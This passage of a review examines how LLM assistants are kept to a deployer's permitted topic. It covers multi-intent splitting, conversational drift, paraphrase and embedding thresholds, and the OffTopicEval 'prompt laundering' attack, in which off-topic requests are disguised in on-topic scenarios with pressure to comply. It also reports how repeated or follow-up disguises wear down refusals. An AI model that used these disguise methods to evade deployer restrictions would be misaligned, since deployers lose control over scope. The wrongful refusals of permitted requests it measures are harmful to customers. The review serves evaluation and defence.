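The obvious remedy is to split the message and score each part. *Known Intents, New Combinations* tests this idea on messages that combine familiar requests, such as playing music and cancelling a meeting. Its method cuts a message at connecting phrases and classifies each piece with a model trained only on single requests. The two models it is compared with process the whole message and were trained on data that included pairs of requests. The table gives the percentage of messages for which each method found exactly the right intents.

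| Test | Small network, whole message | Small BERT, whole message | Split into clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs seen in training | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.2 |
| New pairs | 81.4 | 91.5 | 95.7 |
| New pairs, new connecting phrases | 55.7 | 77.6 | 93.9 |
| New pairs in longer, noisier messages | 18.8 | 48.9 | 62.5 |
| New pairs, new wording of each request | 15.5 | 11.0 | 49.8 |
| Three requests | 0.0 | 0.0 | 91.1 |

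The zeros are weaker evidence against the whole-message models than they seem, because those models were never trained on messages with three requests and never learned to predict that many. BERT's result on longer messages also varied by more than 20 points between runs. But splitting also did best on 240 hand-written messages, with 97.5% correct on new pairs, compared with 41.3% for the better of the other two.

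Splitting is error-prone. When the researcher supplied the correct boundaries, accuracy on the longer messages rose from 62.5% to 100%, so the splitter had caused all the errors on those messages. Real customers also write sentences that depend on each other, as in "You charged me twice. Write to the regulator about it."

This evidence applies to topic gates only by analogy, because every clause in the tests matched a known intent and no method had to reject anything. Scoring each part of a request separately also makes a false alarm more likely. If a gate wrongly flags 5% of permitted sentences and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one sentence in about 40% of ten-sentence billing complaints (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The assistant should therefore decline only the flagged part.

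It is uncertain how often customers combine requests. Six annotators relabelled the test set of *MIntRec2.0* (2024), a benchmark of conversations, giving each utterance up to three intents. Combinations were relatively rare, but an utterance in a conversation is probably shorter than a written complaint. Researchers also remove combinations when they prepare test data. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) started with a corpus that allowed several intents per utterance and reduced these to one, partly by merging intents that occurred together and labelling rare ones out of scope.

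### When two labels fit the same text

A request can belong to both a permitted topic and a forbidden one. Each AGNews story has one label, although a report on a chip maker's profits could reasonably go under business or technology. Shaheen and Mendelson examined how this overlap affects their detector, which tracks the sequence of features through a model's layers. They trained it on Business stories alone, then looked for the Sci/Tech stories it accepted most confidently. These were mostly about earnings and markets, such as a smaller quarterly loss at the computer maker Gateway and higher profits at Intel.

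In the reverse test, the detector was trained on Sci/Tech and most confidently accepted Business stories about technology, including one on Microsoft's messaging software and another on the phone company Cingular's plan to upgrade its data network. Shaheen and Mendelson conclude that many apparent errors come from "true boundary overlap" rather than arbitrary failure.

This is convincing for the stories they print. An assistant for business news should discuss Intel's profits, whichever label the story carries. But they selected the errors most likely to show overlap, because Sci/Tech stories that the detector scores as typical of Business will tend to be about business. They don't count how many of the errors overall are of this kind. When set to catch 95% of off-topic stories, the smaller version of the detector refused 3% of permitted stories with Business as the scope and 50% with Sci/Tech.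 Overlap between the two labels doesn't easily explain this difference, so something else probably contributes, perhaps the greater variety of science stories.

The paper's evidence from inside the model is weaker. For each accepted story, it lists the feature transitions that supposedly explain the low anomaly score. Those for the Gateway story concern acquisitions and financial results, but one of the features listed for the Microsoft story concerns superconductivity. The paper describes choosing the transitions with the highest −log p, which are the least expected ones. These raised the score the most, so they can't explain why it was low.

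### Conversations that drift

An assistant's users can move away from the permitted topic gradually, whereas news stories arrive one at a time and without instructions. *CantTalkAboutThis* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues, 2024) presents a set of conversations for training models to stay on topic when this happens. NVIDIA also used these conversations to train its topic-control model.

The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo invent 60 scenarios, such as booking a flight or closing a bank account, in each of nine domains, and write detailed instructions for an assistant in each scenario. A language model then wrote two conversations per scenario, 1,080 in all, with about ten user messages each. For every conversation, it also wrote five "distractors", user messages that lead away from the scenario, and chose where to insert them. The training data pairs each distractor with a fixed apology. The researchers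 made one version of the dialogues with GPT-4 Turbo and another with Mixtral, an open model.

Some distractors are abrupt, such as a request for a book recommendation after the assistant confirms a flight to Miami. A question about the best beaches near Miami is subtler because the destination connects it to the booking.

Sreedhar and colleagues trained an NVIDIA model with 43 billion parameters and tested it on banking, a domain left out of its training. They used distractors written by GPT-4 Turbo and harder ones written by two dialogue experts.

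| Model | GPT-4 Turbo's distractors deflected | Experts' distractors deflected | On-topic messages refused in the experts' test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74.0% | 52.5% | 0.3% |
| 43B model before this training | 22.9% | 10.1% | 0.9% |
| 43B model trained on GPT-4 Turbo's dialogues | 99.2% | 74.7% | 0.5% |
| 43B model trained on Mixtral's dialogues | 99.8% | 94.9% | 3.3% |

Training helped a great deal, and the improvement carried over to a new domain. It also helped the model stay on topic in long conversations. In a small test, the untrained 43B model engaged with 22% of distractors at the first turn and 86% at the ninth, while the trained version never engaged with more than 2%.

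The scoring probably exaggerates the benefit. A reply counted as a deflection if it contained phrases such as "I am sorry" or "related to the scenario", which the trained models had learned to write. An untrained model that steered the customer back in its own words could have counted as engaging. But this can't explain all of GPT-4 Turbo's misses, because it caught only 58% of the experts' distractors even when the researchers asked it to reason about whether the last message respected the scenario.

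Those distractors also test rules other than staying on topic. GPT-4o classified half of them as breaking rules about the order or tone of the conversation, compared with 29% of the synthetic ones. A few arguably shouldn't count as violations. In the scenario about closing an account, one expert's distractor asks how many pending transactions the customer has, and a bank would presumably want to settle those before closing the account.

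*Aegis2.0* (2025) later combined the dialogues with safety data, treating staying on topic as a form of moderation. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) reports that adding the dialogues to a safety model's training raised its average F1 on custom policies from 0.871 to 0.893.

*EnSToM* (Suh, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) used a steering vector to restrict a small model, Llama 2 7B, without retraining it. The vector is the average difference between the model's internal activity when it deflects a distractor and when it engages with one. Adding the vector to the model's activity pushes it towards deflecting. With only a prompt, the model deflected 28% of distractors and answered 94% of on-topic messages. With constant steering, it deflected 80% of distractors but answered only 70% of on-topic messages.

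To avoid this, Suh and colleagues vary the strength of the push according to the entropy H at layer 16, which measures how widely the model spreads its predictions for the next token. Distractors tended to have lower entropy there. The strength is

C = 1.5 / (1 + e^{5(H − 7.5)}),

which gives about 1.4 at an entropy of 7 and 0.1 at an entropy of 8. The best setting deflected 71% of distractors and answered about 90% of on-topic messages. That is a better balance, but nearly three in ten distractors still got an answer. The models were small and are now old, so this is better evidence for the method than for what a current assistant would do.

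Detecting a change of subject would not solve the problem either. *Beyond Continuity* (2026), which tests how well recent models notice such changes, points out that users routinely switch topics without warning. These switches can stay in scope, as when a customer moves from a late fee to a new payment card. A request can also leave the scope with barely a change of subject, as the traveller's question about beaches does.

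### Who decides where the boundary lies

Whether a question about beaches is off-topic for an airline's assistant depends on what the airline wants, and its instructions may not settle this. Sreedhar and colleagues call the identification of subtle shifts "highly subjective". If people who know the business disagree about a request, a test can't fairly mark a gate wrong for either answer. Suppose two employees label 100 requests close to the edge of the topic and disagree on 20. The gate can match only one employee on each of those 20, so its average agreement with the two can't exceed 90%.

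When a deployer's instructions don't cover a request, the model's developer partly decides how the model should respond. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, gives the example of a recipe assistant whose instructions don't mention other subjects. If a user asks for sports news, the assistant should steer back to cooking, because the request violates the spirit of those instructions. Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a model deployed as customer service for a software product can typically help with a general coding question, since the deployer would probably want it to.

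The two examples are compatible, because coding is much closer to software support than sport is to cooking. But a software company that wanted to keep its assistant away from general coding would have to say so. Otherwise, the company would count an answer as a wrongful acceptance when Anthropic intended the assistant to give it.

Deployers can't always choose which borderline requests to allow. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) describes an assistant that should answer questions about configuring a clinical research platform. If a user asks it to recommend a treatment, even correct advice could breach regulations or professional norms.

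Rules and examples leave different parts of an assistant's scope unclear. A rule such as "do not give tax advice" doesn't settle whether the assistant may say which tax appears on the bill. A pair of examples, with "How much tax did you charge me?" permitted and "Can I deduct it?" refused, settles those two questions but gives little guidance on others. Rules accompanied by such pairs would probably work better than either alone. Only about 2% of the rules in Sreedhar and colleagues' instructions named a forbidden subject.

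### Asking a question or answering in part

An assistant can also ask the customer to resolve the uncertainty. *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition* (den Hengst and Altmeyer, 2024) describes how to decide when to ask, by turning a classifier's uncertainty into a short list of possible intents. In one form of the underlying technique, conformal prediction, the company takes labelled messages that it kept out of training and records the probability that the classifier gave to each correct intent. It then finds the threshold that 95% of these probabilities meet or exceed, say 0.20. For a new message, the assistant lists every intent with a probability of at least 0.20. It proceeds if the list has one intent and asks the customer to choose if there are several.

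The list of possible intents will contain the correct one about 95% of the time if new messages resemble the labelled ones. An off-topic request has no correct intent, so the guarantee doesn't cover it, and den Hengst and Altmeyer propose a separate extension for these requests. A clarifying question is therefore most useful when one reading of the message is permitted. If a customer asks "Is this late fee legal?", the assistant could ask whether they want it to check that the company applied the fee correctly. Too many of these questions would annoy people with simple requests.

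When a message contains two requests and only one is permitted, a partial answer is the natural choice. OpenAI wants its models to say which instruction they can't fulfil and then attempt the rest. Anthropic wants its models to tell users what they can't help with, even without giving a reason, so that users can look elsewhere. A gate that blocks whole messages prevents the model from doing either.

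Users seem to prefer almost any other reply to a flat refusal. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues had 480 people rate replies to requests that could be innocent or harmful. "Partial compliance" had less than half the negative effect of a direct refusal on measures such as satisfaction and perceived helpfulness.

This supports partial answers less than it seems to, because Zheng and colleagues used the term for deliberately vague replies that never admit to refusing anything. Such replies conflict with Anthropic's demand for openness. The study didn't test answering one request and openly declining another. Its "redirection", in which the assistant declines and offers related information, is closer to what a billing assistant would do with a tax question. Redirection did better than a direct refusal but worse than the vague reply.

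### Whether the gate or the scope is at fault

Suppose the scope is "Answer questions about billing", and the assistant tells a customer that she can deduct her invoice from her taxable income. There is a good case that the gate failed, because a new employee with the same instruction would probably know not to give tax advice without being told. Excusing the gate also makes its mistakes hard to prove, since anyone can later describe an error as overlap between topics. GPT-4 Turbo's misses on the experts' distractors show that more detailed instructions don't solve the problem by themselves.

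The argument for blaming the scope is that a gate can't find a boundary that nobody has defined. The employee relies on knowledge of the company that isn't in the instruction, and a colleague might consider a short answer about deductions good service. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, call a prompt underspecified when it omits essential requirements, leaving several valid but inconsistent behaviours possible.

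One study measured how often models meet requirements that their prompts leave out. The researchers collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, including travel advice, and left some out of each prompt. In 41% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. For requirements that apply only under certain conditions, such as mentioning visas for trips abroad, the figure was 23%. An exclusion for tax questions is conditional in the same way, although the study was not about topic restrictions. When the model was updated, compliance was also almost twice as likely to drop sharply for unstated requirements as for stated ones. A billing assistant could therefore start giving tax advice after an update, even if its instructions stayed the same.

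A deployer can separate the two kinds of fault by asking several people who know the business to label near requests using only the written scope. If they agree with one another but not with the gate, the gate is wrong, and if they disagree with one another, the scope needs another sentence. By this standard, a gate that answers "Is this late fee legal?" despite a written exclusion of legal questions has failed, while the example about Intel's profits reflects poor labels. The tax question could be either kind of fault, and running the test would show which.

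Completing the scope adds requirements to the prompt, however, and Yang and colleagues found that models followed stated requirements less reliably as prompts listed more of them, with accuracy falling by up to 19%. They got better results by leaving out requirements that the model already met, which also shortened the prompts by 43%. The telephone company would therefore state the exclusion for tax advice if the assistant keeps giving such advice, and leave out the one for recipes if the assistant already declines to provide them.

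## Reworded and disguised requests

Even when a scope fully defines what users may ask for, they can word the same request in many ways. Most of this variation is innocent. One customer writes "Why did you charge me twice?" and another "I can see two identical payments on my statement." A gate should treat these paraphrases alike. A disguise also keeps the content of a request, but its purpose is to get an off-topic request accepted, as when a user asks for a script that reverses a list of charges "for my billing records".

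One rule covers both cases. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2026), in *OffTopicEval*, define Q(x), the content of a request x, as the minimum information that has to survive for the request to get the same response. A reliable gate g would satisfy

g(x) = g(x′) whenever Q(x) = Q(x′).

The main risk of innocent rewording is that the gate refuses a permitted request. For example, unusual wording can make a billing question too different from the stored examples to be accepted. Disguising an off-topic request makes it more similar to those examples, so the gate wrongly accepts it.

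### What paraphrase does to embedding scores

In *PTEB*, Frank and Afli (2025) measured the effect of paraphrase alone by having a language model reword the texts of standard benchmarks and running five embedding models on both versions. On BANKING77, scores for picking the right intent fell by 5.8 points on average, the largest fall among seven English tasks. The best model's score dropped from 93.7 to 87.9. Frank and Afli suspect that classification depends on keywords, which paraphrase removes. Larger encoders didn't help on tests of sentence similarity, where versions of one encoder with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters lost 4.2, 5.5 and 5.0 points.

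A topic gate would probably lose less than this, because confusing two of BANKING77's overlapping intents doesn't matter if the bank permits both. The rewordings also changed about four words in five on the similarity tests, and some may have changed the meaning. People rated samples in eight languages, not including English, at 4.05 out of 5 on average for similarity to the originals.

Research on semantic caches shows more directly what paraphrase does to a threshold. A semantic cache stores answers and reuses one when a new question's embedding is close enough to that of the stored question. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) sets out the limit of this method. Let k be a stored question, q⁺ a new question that the stored answer fits, and q⁻ one that it doesn't fit. If

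cos(E(k), E(q⁻)) ≥ cos(E(k), E(q⁺)),

where E gives a text's embedding, then every threshold that admits q⁺ also admits q⁻. A nearest-neighbour gate has the same problem. Suppose its closest stored example is "Is this late fee correct?" The question "Is this late fee legal?" probably lies nearer to that example than "Did you work out this penalty properly?" does, so no threshold accepts the paraphrase and refuses the legal question.

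Embedding similarity can be higher between a sentence and its negation than between the sentence and a close rewording. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about grant funding gave a cosine similarity of 0.96, while negating one of the two versions gave 0.98. Goel, Lee and Ramchandran (2025), in *SAGE*, tested for the same fault in long documents. A similarity measure passed if it ranked a copy with typos or synonyms closest to the original, a summary next, and a copy with an altered meaning last. The best of five embedding models passed on 32% of documents and the worst on 1%, while a measure that only counts character edits passed on 33%.

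That test is severe because negating a few sentences leaves most of a long document unchanged. Many of these failures would also be harmless in a topic gate, because "I want a refund" and "I don't want a refund" are both about billing. They matter when the scope depends on a single word, as with the late fee.

Raising the threshold makes matches more accurate but excludes many true ones. In an experiment with pairs of questions from the website Quora, *TweakLLM* (2025) reports that a cache with a threshold of 0.97 was right 97% of the time but found only about a fifth of the true matches. Gating is easier than caching, because a new request only has to resemble something permitted, not repeat it.

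A deployer can set the similarity threshold by measuring how similar innocent paraphrases are. *LaCache* (2026) collects the similarities of 500 such pairs and sets its threshold at their 5th percentile, or at 0.80 if that is lower, so about 95% or more of innocent paraphrases pass. This helps ordinary users but doesn't protect the deployer, because the automated attack in the paper's tests aims for a similarity of 0.85, which is above any threshold set this way. The system also compares the beginnings of responses. Language models used as filters are sensitive to paraphrase too. According to *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), harmful-content filters such as Llama Guard reverse some confident verdicts after a paraphrase.

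### Adding permitted vocabulary to an off-topic request

The crudest disguise adds words from the permitted subject to an otherwise unchanged request. Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi tested two gates against this disguise in *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*, a January 2026 workshop paper. The gates protect a Japanese assistant that answers questions about export control, such as which satellites the rules cover.

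One gate measures a question's cosine similarity to the centroid of 86 permitted questions written by an expert. The other is a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two groups of examples with a flat boundary placed as far as possible from both. The researchers trained it on the same 86 questions and 86 off-topic ones. They then put one to five export-control terms, picked at random from a list of 6,582, in front of each off-topic test question. The table gives the share of 336 such questions that each gate refused.

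| Embedding model | SVM, 1 term | SVM, 5 terms | Centroid, 1 term | Centroid, 5 terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual Gemma 2 | 98% | 51% | 99% | 100% |
| BGE-M3 | 97% | 70% | 71% | 29% |
| Multilingual E5 | 98% | 68% | 55% | 9% |
| Japanese BERT | 96% | 64% | 71% | 58% |
| Sentence-BERT | 89% | 57% | 78% | 20% |

On this test, the SVM refused more of the altered questions than the centroid gate did with four of the five embedding models, at both one term and five. With Multilingual E5, the centroid gate let in nine out of ten altered questions at five terms. Rzepka and colleagues conclude that the centroid gate is more robust, but on this test that holds only for the embedding model in the first row.

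The Gemma result is still striking because refusals rose slightly as the disguise grew. The researchers attribute this to permitted questions forming a tight cluster, so that any extra text, even relevant text, pushes a request out of it. That may be right, but the study never reports how many permitted questions the gates refused, and a gate that refused everything would also score 100%. The same 86 questions supplied both the centroid and its threshold, so new legitimate questions could easily fall outside. If extra terms do push a request out, the gate might also refuse an exporter who pastes a list of product names before asking about them. In any case, a fluent disguise would not look like a string of random terms.

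The researchers also translated 34 off-topic questions into English and gave them to the gates, which had only Japanese examples. The centroid gates refused 79 to 100% of the questions and the SVM gates refused 97 to 100%. Both kinds of gate refused every question when they used Japanese BERT, which was not built to read English. A gate can apparently pass this test by refusing any unfamiliar input, and the study included no permitted questions in English to check for this.

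### How OffTopicEval tests disguise

Lei and colleagues tested language models that use a system prompt to enforce a scope themselves. They wrote prompts for 21 assistants, including a banking helper that explains balances and card activation, and a travel assistant that finds accommodation. Each prompt lists what the assistant should do and what it must refuse, gives rules for resisting manipulation, and ends with a fixed refusal, sample exchanges and a summary. These scopes are far more detailed than "answer questions about billing".

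The plain off-topic requests are 3,351 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the set of exam questions Delcourt and colleagues used for their probe. Each has fewer than 30 words, including the answer options, and every assistant gets the same questions. Llama-3.3 70B then rewrote each question separately for each assistant, placing it in a scenario from that assistant's field. The researchers call this "prompt laundering". It produced 70,371 disguised questions in English, and translation into Chinese and Hindi brought the total to 211,113. For permitted requests, GPT-5 wrote 50 multiple-choice questions per assistant.

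A disguised request must keep the content of the original. To check this, the researchers had another model, Mistral 24B, extract the core of each version and judge whether the two matched, which they did in 98.55% of cases. Where both versions were multiple-choice questions, the researchers also compared the answers, which agreed in about 98.97% of samples.

A separate experiment on the banking assistant's questions casts some doubt on that agreement. Five models answered the original exam questions with 81 to 85% accuracy and the disguised versions with 67 to 71%. Each model gave the same answer to both versions only 73 to 77% of the time. The scenario may have distracted the models, or the rewriting may have damaged more questions than Mistral detected. Either way, off-topic answers obtained by disguising the question are less reliable.

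The overall score is the harmonic mean of two rates. One is A, the share of permitted requests the assistant accepts. The other is R, the average of its refusal rates on plain and disguised off-topic requests:

score = 2AR / (A + R)

Llama-3.3 70B accepted 99.62% of permitted requests and refused 69.73% of plain off-topic requests and 4.21% of disguised ones. R, the average of the two refusal rates, is therefore 36.97%, and the score, the harmonic mean of R and the acceptance rate, is 53.9. The harmonic mean gives a low score to an assistant that refuses everything, but because R is an average, an assistant that accepted every disguised request and handled all others correctly would still score 66.7.

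### Refusals of plain and disguised requests

The table shows English results for all six closed models and the larger open model from each family.

| Model | Permitted accepted | Plain off-topic refused | Disguised refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 100% | 95% | 95% | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 100% | 99% | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 98% | 63% | 89 |
| Mistral 24B | 73% | 100% | 76% | 80 |
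| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 97% | 99% | 37% | 80 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99% | 99% | 29% | 78 |
| GPT-4o mini | 65% | 98% | 93% | 77 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99% | 80% | 36% | 73 |
| Phi-4 15B | 95% | 84% | 28% | 70 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 74% | 94% | 18% | 64 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 8% | 78% | 60 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 100% | 70% | 4% | 54 |

A deployer who tests a model only on plain requests can't tell whether it will refuse disguised ones. Qwen-3 235B and Gemini 2.5 Pro both refused at least 99% of the plain questions, but Qwen accepted 71% of the disguised ones, while Gemini accepted 1%.

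A high refusal rate can also mean that an assistant refuses too much. GPT-4o mini refused 93% of disguised requests, but also more than a third of permitted ones. Llama's 4% refusal rate on disguised requests may slightly exaggerate its weakness because the same model wrote the disguises, although a smaller Llama model refused even fewer.

Claude 3.5 Haiku did far better on disguised requests than on plain ones, which topic alone can't explain. It probably answered plain exam questions because they were harmless, but refused disguised ones because the elaborate scenarios looked like manipulation. The researchers had asked for disguises that also discourage the assistant from refusing, so the test combines a misleading topic with pressure to comply, and some refusals of disguised requests may be reactions to the pressure.

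All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published a rerun on 2026 models. Current flagship models may well do better than GPT-5's 63%. Two models had already passed 95% in 2025, but Lei and colleagues warn that even this is not sufficient. They show both GPT-5 and a Claude Opus model answering a further rewritten coding request, and withhold the method. Testing with a fixed set of disguises also underestimates a persistent user's chance of success. If each new disguise had an independent 5% chance of working, a user who tried 14 would have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

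### Other languages and reasoning modes

Several averages in the paper's running text are inconsistent with one another, so the figures below come from the paper's rows for 12 open models, two from each family.

| Language | Permitted accepted | Plain off-topic refused | Disguised refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 88% | 70% | 26% |
| Chinese | 86% | 64% | 34% |
| Hindi | 81% | 70% | 44% |

Disguises worked best in English, partly because some models refused more requests of all kinds in Hindi. Mistral 24B stopped 97% of disguised requests in Hindi but accepted only 49% of permitted ones. Qwen-3 235B refused 62% of disguised requests in Hindi, up from 29% in English, but still accepted 98% of permitted ones, so a general tendency to refuse doesn't explain its result. The researchers translated the disguises from English, which may have made them less natural and easier to spot.

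The paper reports that Gemma-3 12B's score collapses to 13.9 in Chinese, but the paper's own formula gives about 39 for that row, the same as in English. The published score seems to leave out the plain requests.

Reasoning before answering had mixed effects. The table compares versions of Qwen-3 in English.

| Size | Plain refused, no reasoning | Plain refused, reasoning | Disguised refused, no reasoning | Disguised refused, reasoning |
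|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 60% | 92% | 9% | 49% |
| 8B | 99% | 48% | 46% | 6% |
| 14B | 99% | 61% | 16% | 5% |
| 30B | 82% | 100% | 24% | 93% |
| 32B | 97% | 38% | 17% | 4% |

Lei and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more vulnerable, probably because a model can use its reasoning to justify a request. Three of the five rows fit that conclusion, and the other two, 4B and 30B, contradict it. At those two sizes, the developer had released separate models for reasoning and for direct answers, whereas at the other sizes a single model runs in both modes. The training of the reasoning model may therefore matter more than whether it reasons. This is a guess based on only two exceptions, but a deployer clearly should test the exact version and mode it plans to use.

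### After one disguised request succeeds

In the results so far, each request started a new conversation. In a smaller experiment with the human-resources assistant, the researchers first sent a disguised request that the model was likely to accept, then sent another off-topic request in the same conversation.

| Model | Plain refused, fresh start | Plain refused, after a success | Disguised refused, fresh start | Disguised refused, after a success |
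|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 100% | 53% | 69% | 3% |
| Phi-4 15B | 88% | 59% | 67% | 8% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 98% | 99% | 74% | 23% |
| Mistral 24B | 100% | 99% | 93% | 29% |
| Qwen-3 30B | 100% | 81% | 95% | 70% |

Every model became much easier to fool with a second disguise, and Llama and Phi-4 often answered even undisguised exam questions. A plausible reason is that the conversation now contains an example of the assistant answering such a question, and the model continues the pattern.

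The size of the effect is uncertain because the experiment covers one unusual assistant. Llama refused 69% of disguised requests in this role, compared with 4% across all 21 roles. Earlier permitted questions can also make a model more lenient. In a test with the banking assistant, they changed 3 to 6% of Gemma's and Mistral's verdicts on off-topic questions and none of Qwen-3's. A disguise that the model accepts seems to do far more damage than ordinary conversation, though the two tests are not directly comparable.

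Gates that read each message separately, like those of Chua and colleagues, aren't vulnerable to this, but they can't interpret follow-up messages. A deployer could use both kinds of check, or remove an exchange from the model's context if a later check finds it was off-topic.

### Restating the request or returning to the instructions

The system prompt itself provides some protection. Lei and colleagues built up their prompts one section at a time and retested five models. They describe the result as an effect of length, but the gains were uneven. With four sections, which cover the assistant's role and its permitted and forbidden behaviour, Mistral 24B refused 31% of disguised requests. Adding the fifth section raised this to 72%, and raised refusals from 4% to 21% for Gemma-3 27B and from 8% to 25% for Phi-4. Judging by the prompts printed in the paper, this section contains the rules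 for resisting manipulation. Llama-3.3 barely improved on disguised requests, but its refusals of plain requests rose from 33% to 73%. The last two sections, which contain sample exchanges and a summary, slightly lowered most models' refusals of disguised requests.

The researchers then tried adding two short instructions after the user's message. Query grounding instructs the model to restate the request in its closest minimal form before deciding whether to answer. In terms of the rule above, the model tries to recover Q(x) and judge that instead of x. Prompt grounding instructs the model to set aside the preceding text, return to the system prompt, and then decide whether to answer.

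| Model | Permitted accepted: before / restating / returning | Disguised refused: before / restating / returning | Score: before / restating / returning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 100 / 91 / 98% | 4 / 37 / 85% | 54 / 77 / 95 |
| Qwen-3 30B | 85 / 89 / 86% | 24 / 73 / 97% | 65 / 83 / 92 |
| Phi-4 15B | 95 / 91 / 84% | 28 / 75 / 80% | 70 / 89 / 87 |
| Mistral 24B | 73 / 76 / 80% | 76 / 89 / 99% | 80 / 85 / 89 |
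| GPT-5 | 99 / 98 / 98% | 63 / 75 / 73% | 89 / 92 / 92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 97 / 82 / 57% | 37 / 71 / 94% | 80 / 84 / 71 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 74 / 93 / 37% | 18 / 19 / 69% | 64 / 58 / 51 |

Telling Llama to return to the system prompt made it, the weakest model in the earlier table, nearly as good as the best closed models, though it rejected about one more permitted request in a hundred. The same instruction cut Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's acceptance of permitted requests from 97% to 57%, which would make it useless as a customer service assistant. Gemma did even worse. A model that takes "put the text aside" literally may have no request left to answer. The effect also depends on language. With this instruction, Mistral accepted more permitted requests in English, but its acceptance fell from 75% to 30% in Chinese and from 67% to 19% in Hindi.

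Restating is the safer of the two instructions for permitted requests, at least in English, where no model in the table lost more than 15 points. Its gains are smaller on some models. It did not help Gemma refuse disguised requests, and it cut Gemma's refusals of plain requests from 94% to 64%. GPT-5 still accepted about a quarter of disguised requests with either instruction.

Both instructions also make the model state whether it will answer before it responds. If the original tests lacked that step, some of the improvement may come from the forced decision rather than the grounding. The researchers didn't test users who know about the added text and write their disguises to counter it. The instructions are added to every message, including permitted ones, so their drawbacks affect all customers.

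Changing the model was less promising. Fine-tuning Qwen-3 4B on 2,000 examples from ten assistants cut its refusals of plain requests from 60% to 3%. This was surprising because Yunis and colleagues recommend fine-tuning, though they also found it weak under attack. Steering the model's internal activity improved the score by 3 to 17 points in six pairings of a model and an assistant, but it required a search for the best layer and strength each time. In one pairing, acceptance of permitted requests fell from 77% to 65%.

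A deployer could also use a small model outside the assistant to reduce each message to its minimal form, then pass the result to an ordinary gate. A coding request disguised with billing vocabulary would then reach the gate as "Write a Python script that reverses a list." The deployer would need to test this step separately, because the restatement could also drop the detail that makes a request permitted.

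### How realistic the test is

Few people would ask a bank's assistant a multiple-choice question about virology. Freeloaders want code, essays or recipes. A gate that checks the reply would probably catch a script, but the answer to a disguised exam question may be one letter or one option from a list, which gives the gate almost nothing to inspect. In this respect, the benchmark's requests are harder to catch than real misuse.

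In another respect it is probably easier, because exam questions seem unusually easy to recognise as off-topic. *PVDetector* (2026), which also tests assistants built for one purpose, compared exam questions from MMLU with everyday instructions from Alpaca. In one role, Llama 3.1 8B refused 99% of the exam questions and 84% of the instructions. Two Qwen models showed smaller gaps in the same direction.

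The same Llama model refused only 25% of plain exam questions in OffTopicEval. The two studies used different system prompts and assistants, so the refusal rate depends on the setup as well as the model. Lakara and colleagues found with their banking chatbot that real traffic can be harder still.

Some labels may also be wrong. A small language model checked that each exam question was off-topic for one randomly chosen assistant, but the benchmark then treated the question as off-topic for all 21. A nutrition question judged off-topic for the banking helper might be on-topic for an assistant that supports patients. The detailed lists of forbidden behaviour probably limit such cases.

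The permitted questions are a bigger weakness. Three people labelled each one, and the researchers replaced any without full agreement. This gives clean labels but removes the borderline requests that a strict assistant is most likely to get wrong, so a 99% acceptance rate is little evidence that the assistant would answer a customer who asks which tax appears on her bill. The permitted questions are at least multiple-choice like the exam questions, so a model can't separate the two by format.

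Length and style, however, do separate permitted questions from disguised ones, because the permitted questions are short and direct and the disguised ones sit inside long, detailed scenarios. An assistant that refused every message with an elaborate backstory would do extremely well on this benchmark. It would also refuse a customer who explains over three paragraphs that her accountant needs the March charges sorted into categories before an audit. That is a real billing request, but it reads much like a disguised one. The benchmark has no permitted messages of that kind, so it can't measure how many legitimate requests an assistant wrongly refuses when it resists disguised ones, and the losses it records for the two grounding instructions are probably too low.

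## Changing traffic, thresholds and wrongful refusals

Even a low rate of wrongful refusal can affect many customers, because most of an assistant's traffic is permitted. Suppose the billing assistant receives 100,000 messages, of which 2% are off-topic. A gate that catches 95% of the off-topic messages and wrongly refuses 15% of the permitted ones blocks 1,900 off-topic messages and 14,700 permitted ones. Only about 11% of its refusals are correct. The table compares this gate with two that wrongly refuse fewer permitted messages.

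| Permitted messages refused | Off-topic blocked | Permitted blocked | Refusals that are right, live traffic | Refusals that are right, balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1,900 | 14,700 | 11% | 86% |
| 5% | 1,900 | 4,900 | 28% | 95% |
| 1% | 1,900 | 980 | 66% | 99% |

The share of refusals that are right is the gate's precision. If π is the share of traffic that is off-topic, r the share of off-topic messages caught and f the share of permitted messages refused, then

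precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

In a balanced test π is 0.5, and in the example it is 0.02. The rates r and f stay the same in live traffic if each kind of message stays the same, but precision changes with π. Lakara and colleagues trained a gate for a bank's chatbot and tested it on a set where 23% of queries were off-topic. About half of its refusals were right. With the same r and f but only 2% of queries off-topic, 6% of its refusals would be right.

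Filters for harmful content show the same effect on real messages. *Bielik Guard* (2026) compares several of them on 3,000 random prompts from Polish users. Its own filter, also called Bielik Guard, flagged 2.8% of the prompts, and 78% of those flags were correct. Qwen3Guard flagged 19%, and only 11% of its flags were correct. *Baszta* (2026) points out that a filter that flags a lot can still do well on test sets in which 44% or more of the texts are harmful, so rankings from such sets don't carry over to live traffic. In the *Bielik Guard* comparison, annotators checked only the flagged prompts, so they couldn't count what each filter missed.

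### Which changes need a new threshold

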